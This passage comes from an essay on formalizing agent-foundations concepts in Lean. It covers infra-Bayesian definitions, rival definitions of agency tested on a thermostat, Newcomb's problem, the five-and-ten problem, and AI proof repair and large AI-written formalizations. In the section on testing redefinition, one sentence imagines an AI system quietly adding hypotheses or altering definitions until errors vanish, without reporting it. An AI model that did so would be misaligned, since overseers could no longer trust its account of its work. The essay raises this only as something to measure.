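Four of the nine revisions changed the concept itself, whereas almost none of the revisions to schemes, graphs or mathlib's core definitions did. Hiding the definition would have protected dependent work from only one of the four. It would have worked in that case because Appel and Kosoy had already let the user choose the value of the excluded branch. They had done so for a different reason, to keep an agent's later decisions consistent with its earlier plans.

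### What a Lean version would have to settle

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have formalized infra-Bayesianism in Lean or any other proof assistant, and there seems to be no published redefinition more recent than the 2025 one. What follows about Lean is therefore a prediction. The obvious way to write the worst-case expectation for finitely many outcomes is:

```lean
import Mathlib

noncomputable def worst {X : Type} [Fintype X]
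    (B : Set ((X → ℝ) × ℝ)) (f : X → ℝ) : ℝ :=
  sInf ((fun M : (X → ℝ) × ℝ => (∑ x, M.1 x * f x) + M.2) '' B)

example {X : Type} [Fintype X] (f : X → ℝ) : worst ∅ f = 0 := by
  simp [worst]
```

The definition takes a set `B` of pairs `(m, b)` and payoffs `f`, computes m(f) + b for each pair, and returns the infimum, `sInf`. The example shows that the result is 0 if `B` is empty, because Mathlib has to assign some value to the infimum of an empty set of real numbers and uses 0 as a junk value. But an empty set is a contradictory belief, which according to the 2021 work should have the highest possible value. Lean would accept this definition even though an agent that defied a prediction would get the worst payoff instead of Nirvana, which would give Murphy an incentive to mispredict.

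The remedy is to let the result be any number from 0 to 1, or any real number or infinity, because in those ordered sets the infimum of the empty set is the top value. The author would then have to choose between the two ranges. Appel and Kosoy took about eight months to see that this choice also determines the value of Nirvana. A Lean user would have to make the choice in the first few lines, but might well pick a range for convenience and not notice that it mattered.

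Lean would probably have helped more with the metric and the logic. In both cases a function had to be continuous but was not, and an attempt to prove continuity would have failed. Lean would have helped little with the monotonicity principle, which was consistent and well understood, or with the upper completion, where both options work and the choice depended on what a belief was meant to be. A library built on sets of sa-measures in 2020 would have made proofs about belief functions even longer, and its author would have had to rewrite most of those proofs the following year.

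## Agency and counterfactuals under rival definitions

Kosoy and Appel were revising their own theory, so it was usually clear which definition had replaced which. No single group has that authority over agency or counterfactuals. Different groups have defined them for different purposes, and the old definitions stay in use alongside the new ones. To see how much the definitions of agency differ, we can apply several of them to the same thermostat. Every minute it checks the room's temperature, then switches the heater on if the room is colder than its setting and off if it is warmer.

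### Some utility function always fits

In economics and much of AI, an agent is a system whose policy (its plan for every situation) maximizes expected utility. If we call a system an agent whenever its policy maximizes some utility function, then what counts as an agent depends on which utility functions we allow. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) lets utility depend on the whole history of a system's inputs and outputs.

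With that much freedom, every policy maximizes some utility function. The thermostat maximizes the number of minutes in which its heater is on after a cold reading or off after a warm one. A faulty thermostat that heats warm rooms maximizes the number of minutes in which its heater is off after a cold reading or on after a warm one. A stone maximizes the number of minutes in which it does nothing. In the Lean example at the start, the stone met the definition because its utility function was constant, and we could rule that out by requiring the chosen act to be strictly better than the others. That requirement doesn't help here, because each of these utility functions makes the system's actual policy strictly better than any policy that acts differently.

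The thermostat is therefore an agent, but so is everything else. The usual remedy is to let utility depend only on certain things, such as the room's temperature. The faulty thermostat still counts as an agent, because it does well at keeping the room far from its setting. Shimi tried limiting how complex a goal can be, which also requires someone to choose the limit.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues accept that we can describe any system as an agent, and ask how good a description that is. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished between predicting a system from its physical workings and predicting it by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. They call a system described in the first way a device. If both kinds of description are equally likely beforehand, then

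P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the average probability of the observed behaviour over a list of possible goals, and M_d is its average probability over a list of possible devices.

Orseau and colleagues say the thermostat is on a "knife edge", because "heat if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. A simplified version of their formulas gives the same result for a thermostat that gets five cold and five warm readings and responds correctly to all ten.

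- As a device, it has one unknown probability of switching the heater on after a cold reading and another after a warm one. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, five correct responses to cold readings have probability 1/6. So do five correct responses to warm readings, and M_d = 1/36.
- As an agent, it has one of three equally likely goals: to keep the room near the setting, as hot as possible, or as cold as possible. It also has a single unknown error rate. If the goal is to stay near the setting, ten correct responses have probability 1/11. The other two goals fit badly and add almost nothing, so M_g is about 1/33.

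The probability that the thermostat is an agent is then about 52%. After a hundred correct responses it rises to 90%, because one error rate explains them all. But if the list has twenty goals instead of three, and the extra seventeen fit as badly as "as hot as possible", the probability after ten readings is only about 15%.

The thermostat is the same in all three calculations. Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative because the answer depends on what the observer considers likely. They also assume that someone has already separated the system from its surroundings and identified its inputs and outputs. Their experiments, in which a triangle moved around a grid with coloured balloons, gave sensible results. The method gave a probability of about 99.9% that a triangle heading straight for a balloon was an agent, and almost zero for one running in circles. But they found that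 with one choice of prior, nearly everything may look like an agent. To correct this, they suggest squaring the weight of each utility function, which looks like the kind of arbitrary choice that Wentworth criticized.

### Would it adapt?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau's method considers only what a system actually does, so it could classify a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. They also point out that the method struggles when there are few possible behaviours. Our thermostat has only four possible fixed rules, so a list of its responses is about as short as a description of a goal.

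Kenton and colleagues propose instead that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when the effects of its actions changed. To make this exact, they use causal models, in which arrows show what influences what. They give each ordinary variable V a partner, the mechanism variable Ṽ, which determines how V depends on its direct causes. For the thermostat, let D be whether the heater is on and U how comfortable the room is. Then D̃ is the thermostat's rule, and Ũ is the way that heating affects comfort. There is a *terminal* arrow from Ũ to D̃ if:

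1. D̃ responds to changes in Ũ even when U has no further effects, and
2. D̃ stops responding to them when D has no effects.

The first condition identifies things that matter for their own sake, and the second requires that the rule responds because of what D achieves. If there is a terminal arrow, D is an agent's decision and U is something that agent values.

Suppose someone changes the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch it on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat alone as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with its design process, because the designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. Similarly, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer adapts after training.

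Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, a procedure based on these tests finds all the decisions and utilities in a system, with no false positives. One assumption is that every agent maximizes expected utility, whatever the experimenter changes, so the theorem relies on the older definition to describe the agents that the procedure is supposed to discover. Another is that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way, which is easier in a simulation than with people.

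### A matrix of options

Other researchers start from the options an agent has. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds as a triple (A, E, ·). A is a set of acts, E is a set of states of the environment, and · is a function that gives a world a·e for each act a and state e. For the thermostat, we could use the temperature of the room as the world:

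| | Cold night | Mild night |
|---|---|---|
| Always off | 10° | 17° |
| Always on | 20° | 27° |
| Follow the sensor | 20° | 20° |

In the slides *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) defines what such an agent can bring about. The agent can *ensure* a set of worlds if some row lies entirely inside the set, *prevent* the set if some row lies entirely outside it, and *control* the set if it can do both. Here the agent controls whether the room is at 20°, because following the sensor ensures it and staying off prevents it.

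But a real thermostat always follows its sensor. If we keep only the third row, where it does so, the agent can ensure 20° but can't prevent it. It controls nothing, since a single row can't both ensure an outcome and prevent it. Both matrices are Cartesian frames, so the thermostat is an agent in each, as a stone would be in a frame with one act. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that an agent can choose freely among its acts, and they study how sets of acts combine. They were not trying to distinguish agents from other things, and their definition doesn't require an agent to have beliefs or goals.

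Even the sequence that introduced Cartesian frames changed one of its definitions. One of its posts, *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, redefines ensuring in terms of morphisms. A morphism from one frame to another is a map from the first frame's acts to the second's, together with a map from the second's environments back to the first's, such that the resulting worlds match. An agent can ensure S if there is a morphism to its frame from one that has a single act and S as its environment. Such a morphism exists exactly when the agent's frame has a row that lies inside S, so the new definition is equivalent to the old one.

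### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has not brought the definitions closer together. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a bounded agent as a policy that takes a goal as input and achieves any goal up to some depth n nearly as reliably as an optimal policy, with the shortfall limited by a failure rate δ. A thermostat accepts only goals about temperature, so it fails this definition if the goals are at all varied. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) requires deliberation with a model of the world, which excludes thermostats, but allows that other fields may need other concepts. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) places a thermostat below the minimum for an agent because it compares temperatures without appraising what matters.

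*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes Wooldridge and Jennings, who complained in 1995 that nobody could find a universally accepted definition of the term. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* goes further and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because any measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

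*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (October 2026) defines an agent as four parts, (G, Π, M, E), which include its goals G and a policy generator Π. The paper deliberately leaves open what kind of function Π is and what it means to satisfy a goal, and it leaves a rigorous model to later research. Anyone writing this definition in Lean would have to make those choices first.

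| Definition | Is the thermostat an agent? | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes some utility function over histories | Yes, like everything else | Nothing, unless they restrict the utility functions |
| Orseau and colleagues | Roughly an even chance, depending on the observer | Inputs and outputs, possible goals and devices, prior weights |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not alone, but yes together with its design process | Variables, and experiments that change their mechanisms |
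| Cartesian frames | Yes, in any frame that gives it acts | A division into acts and environment |
| *General agents contain world models* | Only if the goals are few and concern temperature | A set of goals, a maximum depth and a failure rate |
| *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* | No | A judgement about what counts as appraisal |

### Which theorems about agents would survive

Suppose a Lean library had defined an agent as anything that maximizes some utility function over histories, and the field then adopted Kenton and colleagues' causal definition. Every theorem about all agents would remain true, because the old definition counted everything as an agent and such theorems therefore covered all policies. But the theorem that every policy belongs to an agent would become false. Results about optimal policies would still be useful, since Kenton and colleagues assume that agents are optimal.

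If the field moved from the causal definition to Orseau's, there would no longer be a definite set of agents. Each theorem of the form "if this is an agent, then…" would need restating with a probability or a threshold. Kenton's theorem about discovering agents would still be true of causal models, but no one could use it to discover agents in the new sense.

The theorems about Cartesian frames would still be true if researchers stopped using the frames. Garrabrant proves, for example, that an agent that can ensure a set of worlds can also ensure any set that contains it. A thermostat that can ensure 20° can therefore ensure a temperature between 15° and 25°. The theorem holds for any table of options, whether or not the thing that has the options is an agent.

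Most of the theorems would therefore still hold as facts about policies, causal models or matrices, but not as facts about agency. A library that used names such as `OptimalPolicy`, `CausalGame` and `Frame` would need few changes. If it had named one of these `Agent`, and others had built on it, each later author would have to check which theorems were still about agents.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, what an agent should choose depends on how we define counterfactuals. The agent faces an open box that contains 1,000 dollars and a closed box that contains either a million dollars or nothing. It can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

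Researchers have at least three ways to calculate what each choice is worth:

- **Conditioning** treats the choice as evidence. If the agent takes one box, the closed box is probably full, because the predictor is usually right.
- **Intervention**, in Judea Pearl's theory of causality, sets the choice from outside and cuts the links from its causes. The prediction was made earlier, so the chance that the box is full stays the same. Call it 50%.
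- **Policy-level counterfactuals** vary the rule that the agent follows. The predictor bases its prediction on that rule, so the prediction changes too.

| Method | One box, in dollars | Both boxes, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 |
| Intervention | 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 | 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 501,000 |
| Policy | 990,000 | 11,000 |

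Under intervention, taking both boxes is worth 1,000 dollars more, whatever the chance that the closed box is full. Intervention is often the more sensible method. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) describes a learner that treats its past actions as interventions so that it doesn't mistake them for evidence about the world.

Conditioning and policy-level reasoning do not always agree. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a game in which Alice gets a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then announces his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs 25 cents if Bob thinks she always hides her card. If she conditions on the card she has seen, she should therefore show it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know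 that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever her card is high. That policy costs 50 cents on average, while always hiding the card costs 25, so policy-level reasoning favors hiding it.

Kenton and colleagues' causal models can represent both intervention and policy-level reasoning because they have separate variables for an agent's act and the rule behind it. Setting the rule can change a prediction of the act, but setting the act itself does not. A library that started with these models could postpone choosing between the two methods.

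A *logical* counterfactual is harder to define. Suppose the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's program, and the program takes both boxes. The program's choice is then a fact of logic, like the sum of two numbers. Asking what would have happened if it had taken one box means assuming a contradiction, from which anything follows in ordinary logic. Most people want the answer to be a million dollars, since the copy would have behaved differently too. Demski and Garrabrant list the general problem of defining logical counterfactuals as open.

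### The five and the ten

The trouble can arise even without a predictor. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants as much money as possible chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Demski and Garrabrant show how a reasonable-looking program can choose the five.

The agent's program has access to its own source code and that of the universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof of one where x is greater than y, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0".

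1. Suppose that P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five.
2. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the ten. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The proof system can establish this itself by reasoning about the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

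Löb's theorem, from 1955, applies to any proof system strong enough to reason about its own proofs. If the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P. So it can prove this conditional only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because one would expect a trustworthy system to be able to prove it for every statement.

The proof uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "if Ψ has a proof, then P is true." Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then the system can prove both Ψ and that Ψ has a proof, so it can prove P. We assumed that if P has a proof, P is true, so P is true. We have shown that if Ψ has a proof, P is true, which is Ψ itself. Ψ therefore has a proof, so P is true.

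The agent's reasoning is logically valid. The second half of P is true as an if-then statement but false as a counterfactual, since an agent that took the ten would get ten. More time to think doesn't help the agent, because it finds the misleading proof by searching longer. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for short proofs first and takes whichever bill comes out better. It chooses correctly in this universe, but it may fail in one that pays the same amounts through a more complicated program, where the shortest proof can be misleading.

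Conditioning has a related problem. The value of an act is the expected money that comes from taking it, divided by the probability of taking it. If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, that is 0/0. On paper the calculation stops there. In Lean it doesn't, because mathlib sets division by zero to zero:

```lean
import Mathlib

noncomputable def valueIf (money chance : ℝ) : ℝ := money / chance

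example : valueIf 5 1 = 5 := by simp [valueIf]  -- the five
example : valueIf 0 0 = 0 := by simp [valueIf]  -- the ten
```

If an agent is certain it will take the five, it values the five at 5 and the ten at 0. It then takes the five, so its certainty is justified. A careless formalization would hide this fault, which is obvious in the paper version.

Giving the agent some uncertainty avoids dividing by zero, but its estimates may still be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a robot that always turns left and could turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would then be damaged. Occasional random experiments would help, but a random act can have different consequences from a habit. For example, an employer who judges character well may not foresee a guard's single random theft, but would refuse to hire a guard whose policy is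 to steal.

### Was a proof assistant needed?

Researchers were already discussing the five-and-ten problem in 2013. They found the fault without a proof assistant, but they needed a definition exact enough for Löb's theorem to apply. Lean would have accepted the agent's program, just as it accepted the stone. The fault would have shown up only if someone had tried to prove that the agent takes the ten.

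They would have had to describe proof search inside Lean just to state that claim, which is a large job. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, did this for programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. Their formalization has about 159,000 lines and took about two months, with AI models writing most of the code. One of the programs, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they search long enough, by much the same argument that shows the other agent takes the five.

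*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studied these programs using a list of conditions for a proof system, without choosing a particular one. Duclaux and colleagues had to choose one. They refuted an example from the earlier paper and solved one of its open problems, which asked what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so they must act differently. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

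This argument depends on the choice of proof system. Duclaux and colleagues represent the two actions as 0 and 1, but their axioms don't specify which is which, so swapping the actions in a proof gives another proof of the same length. If the axioms had made cooperation 0 and defection 1, the argument would not work as it stands. Duclaux and colleagues claim the result only for their own system. They also give the argument on paper, so it isn't clear how much Lean contributed beyond checking it.

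Some outcomes also depend on an unsolved question about how long a proof must be to show that a search of a given length fails. They proved what happens under each answer, adopted one answer as a labelled convention, and repeated their analysis with the other. This let them use an exact definition without committing later work to a guess.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the related open problem of how much longer the shortest proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem can be than a given proof of its hypothesis. An answer would help show how long an agent must search before it finds a misleading proof.

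### Which theorems about counterfactuals would survive

Theorems about probability and causal graphs would hold under any definition of counterfactuals, but theorems about the value of acts might not. For example, the dominance principle holds that an act is worth more than another if it does better in every possible state of the world. Under intervention this is a theorem, provided that acts do not affect the state. Under conditioning it is false. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays 1,000 dollars more than taking only the closed box, whether or not the closed box is full, yet its value under conditioning is 979,000 dollars lower.

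Other theorems hold for conditioning but fail for intervention. Under conditioning, the average value of an agent's acts, weighted by how likely it is to choose each one, equals the money it expects overall. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose either of two acts, and a predictor that is right 99% of the time pays the agent 100 dollars for a correct prediction. Conditioning values each act at 99 dollars, which is the amount the agent expects overall. Intervention values each act at 50 dollars because it breaks the link between act and prediction.

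Some theorems hold under every definition of value, but the acts they pick out depend on the definition. One example is the theorem that any finite list of acts has one with the highest value. If someone replaced conditioning with intervention in a Lean library's definition of value, this theorem would still compile, since it holds for any way of assigning numbers to acts. In Newcomb's problem, though, the best act would change from taking one box to taking both, without Lean reporting an error.

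Changing logics could do more damage. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if agents can form self-referential sentences. In some of these logics, for example, whatever an agent knows is true, and Löb's theorem then makes every statement provable. If a library added such sentences to one of these logics, all of its old theorems would still be provable, but their negations would be too.

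A theory can also stay in use after some researchers lose interest in it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) proposed provability as a framework for counterfactual reasoning between programs. A commenter on *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, a post that extended this work, called the approach "increasingly deprecated" and preferred logical inductors, which assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Yet people have formalized the older approach in Lean more than once. Besides Duclaux and colleagues' version, there is a library by A. M. Berns that puts no limit on proof length, and *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* covers nine programs. Formalizers may well prefer a theory with sharp theorems to a newer one that other researchers consider more promising, which could keep an old definition in use even if it would be easy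 to replace.

### Can mathematics settle it?

Researchers in agent foundations disagree about whether they can find the right definitions through mathematics and argument alone. Alex Altair, in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, hopes for something like the theory of computation, which nearly everyone agrees captures what it means to follow a definite procedure. Altair tests definitions against a list of examples that includes a ball rolling downhill, biological evolution, humans and the entire universe, but sees no clear role for experiments. Altair thinks it would be dishonest to run experiments now, because the only reason to do so would be that scientists are supposed to run them.

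One commenter asked what Altair's feedback loops were and how anyone would know whether the work was making real progress. Another replied that Einstein spent about ten years on relativity before he had a result to publish, and that demanding quick feedback could push people towards problems that are merely easy to check. Sceptics elsewhere complain that theorists seldom apply their definitions to existing language models, although a theory of all agents ought to cover them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* partly agrees with the sceptics and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

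Choosing a definition early is riskier for agency than it was for computation. In the 1930s, Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others defined computation in very different ways, and their definitions turned out to be provably equivalent. A library could have adopted any of them and switched later without losing a theorem. The rival definitions of agency are not equivalent, because some count a thermostat as an agent and others do not. *Deconfusion*, an introductory page on agent foundations, acknowledges that researchers have strong intuitions about which formal objects should be definable but have not yet managed to define them.

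Mathematics has still ruled out some definitions by showing that unrestricted utility functions fit any behaviour, and that an agent reasoning about its own choices can conclude that it should take $5 over $10. It can't determine whether to count a thermostat's designers as part of the agent, because both answers are consistent and the better one depends on what the definition is for. Experiments could provide some of the evidence for choosing between definitions. Orseau and colleagues suggest checking whether their probabilities match human judgements, and Kenton's definition specifies experiments to run on real systems. A Lean library could record the results as examples once someone has run the tests.

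## Whether AI provers make redefinition cheap

If researchers agree that a library has the wrong definition of an agent, someone has to replace it and repair the files that depend on it. The hypothetical refactor of a definition with 400 dependent files took 30 to 75 hours, and real refactors stall when volunteers run out of time. AI systems now write Lean proofs much faster than people do. If they can reprove a library after every change, dependent files no longer make a definition hard to replace, and choosing one too early does little harm.

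That argument covers only part of the work. Replacing a definition involves getting the proofs to compile again. If the new definition changes the concept, rather than being equivalent to the old one, someone also has to decide what each old theorem should now say. Nearly all the evidence so far is about getting proofs to compile.

### Proof repair without language models

Programs could repair some proofs before language models were much good at writing them. Ringer describes Pumpkin Pi, a tool for Rocq that moves proofs between equivalent types. Two types are equivalent if there is a function from each to the other and the two functions undo each other. The user supplies the old type, the new type and a proof about the old one, and the tool works in three steps:

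1. It finds the two functions, or takes a description of them from the user, and matches each way of building or taking apart an old object with a counterpart for new objects.
2. It goes through the old proof and puts in the counterparts, so that the new proof no longer mentions the old type.
3. It translates the result into the kind of commands that people write.

One of Ringer's examples replaces unary numbers, where 3 is the successor of the successor of the successor of 0, with binary ones. In Rocq, (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 is true by definition for unary numbers but needs a proof for binary numbers, so the tool has to insert a lemma wherever the old proof implicitly relied on the definition. Ringer had to mark those places by hand, and the work took about as long as experts had needed without the tool. The tool helped more in other cases. For example, Ringer used it to write, in a few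 hours, proofs about fixed-length lists that days of work by hand had failed to produce.

Removing the old type greatly shortened the proof of one theorem about binary trees. When fully expanded, Pumpkin Pi's proof had 85 lines. The proof from another tool, which defined the new functions in terms of the old ones and converted back and forth, had 1,463,184.

None of this covers a change of concept. A repaired proof establishes the same theorem as the old one, in the same way, once we translate between the types. After a change of concept, some of the old theorems ought to fail, and there may be no equivalence between the old and new types. For example, if there are infinitely many acts, many things satisfy the first toy definition of an agent and nothing satisfies the second, so no pair of functions can form an equivalence between them.

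When a new definition generalizes the old one, the repair can be partly automated. After a user added a new kind of expression to a small programming language, Ringer treated the new language as the old one plus an extra case. Pumpkin Pi carried over the functions for the old cases and left the extra case to the user, but this saved no time. Ringer hoped that later tools would handle relations other than equivalences, and wasn't sure how one of Lean's built-in assumptions about equality would affect the method there.

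### Refactoring with language models

Language models don't need an equivalence, since they can try to write a new proof. Several systems from 2026 do this for existing Lean proofs, under the name "refactoring."

*Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve AI-written proofs that compile but are hard to read or reuse. The system picks out fragments of a proof, designs more general helper lemmas, proves them, and rewrites the original proof to use them. An AI judge scored the results for structure, reuse, readability, and the quality of lemma statements and individual proof steps. On 96 proofs of competition problems, the average score was 4.19, against 3.75 for a strong general coding agent. On 12 proofs from the 2025 Putnam competition, it was 4.27 against 3.96. The judge agreed with human reviewers about which version was better on 75% of a sample of 28 problems, so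 small differences shouldn't count for much. The largest gains were in the lemma statements, which is encouraging for anyone who wants AI to build interfaces. But the rules of the task allow only additions, so the system can't change the theorem or any existing definition.

In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) give a language model a searchable bank of 9,237 strategies for shortening proofs, each labelled with the Lean versions it works in and its effect on compile time. The system shortened competition proofs by 70% to 88% on average, and proofs from four research projects by 20% to 34%. On one set of problems, the version that aimed only to shorten proofs cut the average compile time by about 1.5 seconds but made a few proofs many times slower to check.

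A third system won the open-source track of Lean Refactor Arena, a 2026 competition. Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026), in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, combined OpenAI's coding tool with an openly released model that they did not train further. The score for each problem is the average of three percentages: the reduction in the proof's length, the reduction in Lean's work to check it, and the share of required Lean versions that accept it. The system averaged 82.07 on 60 problems after two days of search, and 82.18 after an automatic clean-up. Since its final proofs passed every required version, the reductions in length and checking work must have averaged about 73%. A candidate that changes the theorem's statement scores zero.

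All three systems therefore measure how well AI can find another proof of the same theorem. A high score is only weak evidence of how well AI can handle redefinition, where the statement itself may have to change.

The closest thing to a test under changing definitions is an experiment by Lu and colleagues on 194 proofs written for one version of Lean, along with shortened versions of them. Ten Lean versions later, 140 of the originals still compiled, compared with 166 of the shortened proofs, though on a harder set of problems the shortened proofs did worse than the originals. More than a quarter of the 194 originals broke, even though they concerned competition mathematics whose meaning had not changed. The experiment measures how much breaks when a library changes but not repair, because the system did not retry the proofs that failed.

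Mathlib's history could supply a proper test. Researchers could give an AI system the library as it stood just before contributors changed the definition of the integral, along with the new definition, and compare the system's repairs with the contributors' repairs. A harder test would use a change that makes some old theorems false. It would measure how often the system reports that they are false, and how often it adds a hypothesis or adjusts the new definition until the errors go away, without saying so.

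### Eleven days and 13 million lines

AI provers have become very fast at proving known statements. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n is greater than 2. People had expected this to take years, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents took eleven days. They produced about 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. The people involved occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

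The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build. Prove2Me maps which statements depend on which and stores each statement separately from its proof. This separation is a strict interface, so an agent can replace a proof without affecting anything that uses the theorem.

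Two other projects provide similar evidence. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents directed by its staff had formalized the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The formalization exposed errors, most of them minor, in the human proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. The most striking example of reproving is the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge released a proof of 17 million lines, and a version with 76,000 lines, over 200 times shorter, followed five days later. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms both versions.

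The Fermat run gives a crude estimate of how long it would take to reprove mathlib. At the agents' rate per line, mathlib's 2 million lines would take under two days, and at their rate per theorem, its 230,000 theorems would take nearly three months. The true figure could lie outside that range, because the agents' theorems and mathlib's differ greatly in size. But even three months is short for a library that took hundreds of people years to write. So for equivalent redefinitions, the argument that AI makes change easy looks basically right, provided that someone pays for the computing, which in the Fermat run included about six billion output tokens.

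### Why Fermat's Last Theorem is forgiving

The Claude agents also wrote many definitions, but this is weak evidence that AI can handle that part of a theory, because the statement of the final theorem doesn't depend on those definitions. It mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, and a separate program confirmed that it matches the statement in mathlib.

The proof also partly tests its own definitions. Roughly, it shows that a solution to Fermat's equation would give rise to a certain modular form (a highly symmetric function), and then that no such form exists. If the AI provers' definition of a modular form had been too narrow, the first half would have been false or harder to prove, and if it had been too broad, the second half would have failed. A theorem about agents usually lacks this protection because its conclusion depends on the definition of an agent.

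The classification of finite simple groups is a riskier case because its statement, that every finite simple group belongs to one of several families or is one of 26 sporadic groups, contains many definitions. People had worked on those definitions long before the AI project. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) wrote the statement in Lean, using an axiom that can stand in for any proof, and defined most of the sporadic groups explicitly by generators and relations. If an error left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail, but an error that added something extra could go unnoticed.

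In a new theory, the definitions are most of the work. Min, He and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, use that name for having AI formalize a whole theory, from its basic notions up. They divide a formal theory into layers, with Euclid's geometry as the example:

- The bottom layer has primitive notions such as points, the relation "on the same side of a line", and the axioms that govern them.
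- The next layer defines angles and triangles in terms of these.
- Above that come notation, basic lemmas and tools for writing proofs.
- The top layer has the theorems that people want, such as Pythagoras's.

The best reported method translated 71.4% of top-layer statements correctly, but people had written all the layers below. Reportedly, no method had attempted those lower layers. The Fermat agents have since gone somewhat further, although they built on mathlib and could look up the intended meaning of each concept in papers by Wiles, Mazur and Ribet. Nobody has written the bottom layer for agency or counterfactuals in a form that others accept.

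Min and colleagues also explain why it is hard to check automatically that a translation is right. We might ask a prover to show that two versions of a statement are equivalent, but any two provable statements are equivalent in this sense, so "1 + 1 = 2" would pass as a translation of Fermat's Last Theorem. We could restrict what the prover may use, but then we have to decide how strictly. The integral of 2x³ ln(x² + 1) from 0 to 1 is exactly 1/4, so a short calculation turns "this integral is positive" into "1/4 is positive", yet most readers would say that these are different theorems. If an AI system restates a hundred theorems after a redefinition, the same problem arises for each one.

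### Zipline programs

A paper from November 2026 is closer to the case of an unsettled theory. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, has been looking for algorithms that predict the next letter of a sequence efficiently and with provably few mistakes. The acceptable number of mistakes depends on the sequence's complexity, so Kosoy needed ways to measure complexity. Some early candidates depended on an arbitrary choice of number base, and Kosoy introduced *zipline programs* partly to avoid this.

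A zipline program builds a word by interleaving shorter ones. It takes one letter from each in turn and stops at the first missing letter, so zipping abc, AB and 1234 gives aA1bB2c. The program can reuse a piece, and its size is the total number of pieces listed in its steps. The zipline complexity of a word x, written ZLC(x), is the size of the smallest program whose output begins with x. A second measure, ARC(x), is the fewest instructions needed to describe x, where each instruction either spells out a single letter or copies evenly spaced letters from earlier in the word. Three instructions are enough for abababab… of any length: the first letter is a, the second is b, and every later letter equals the one two places before it.

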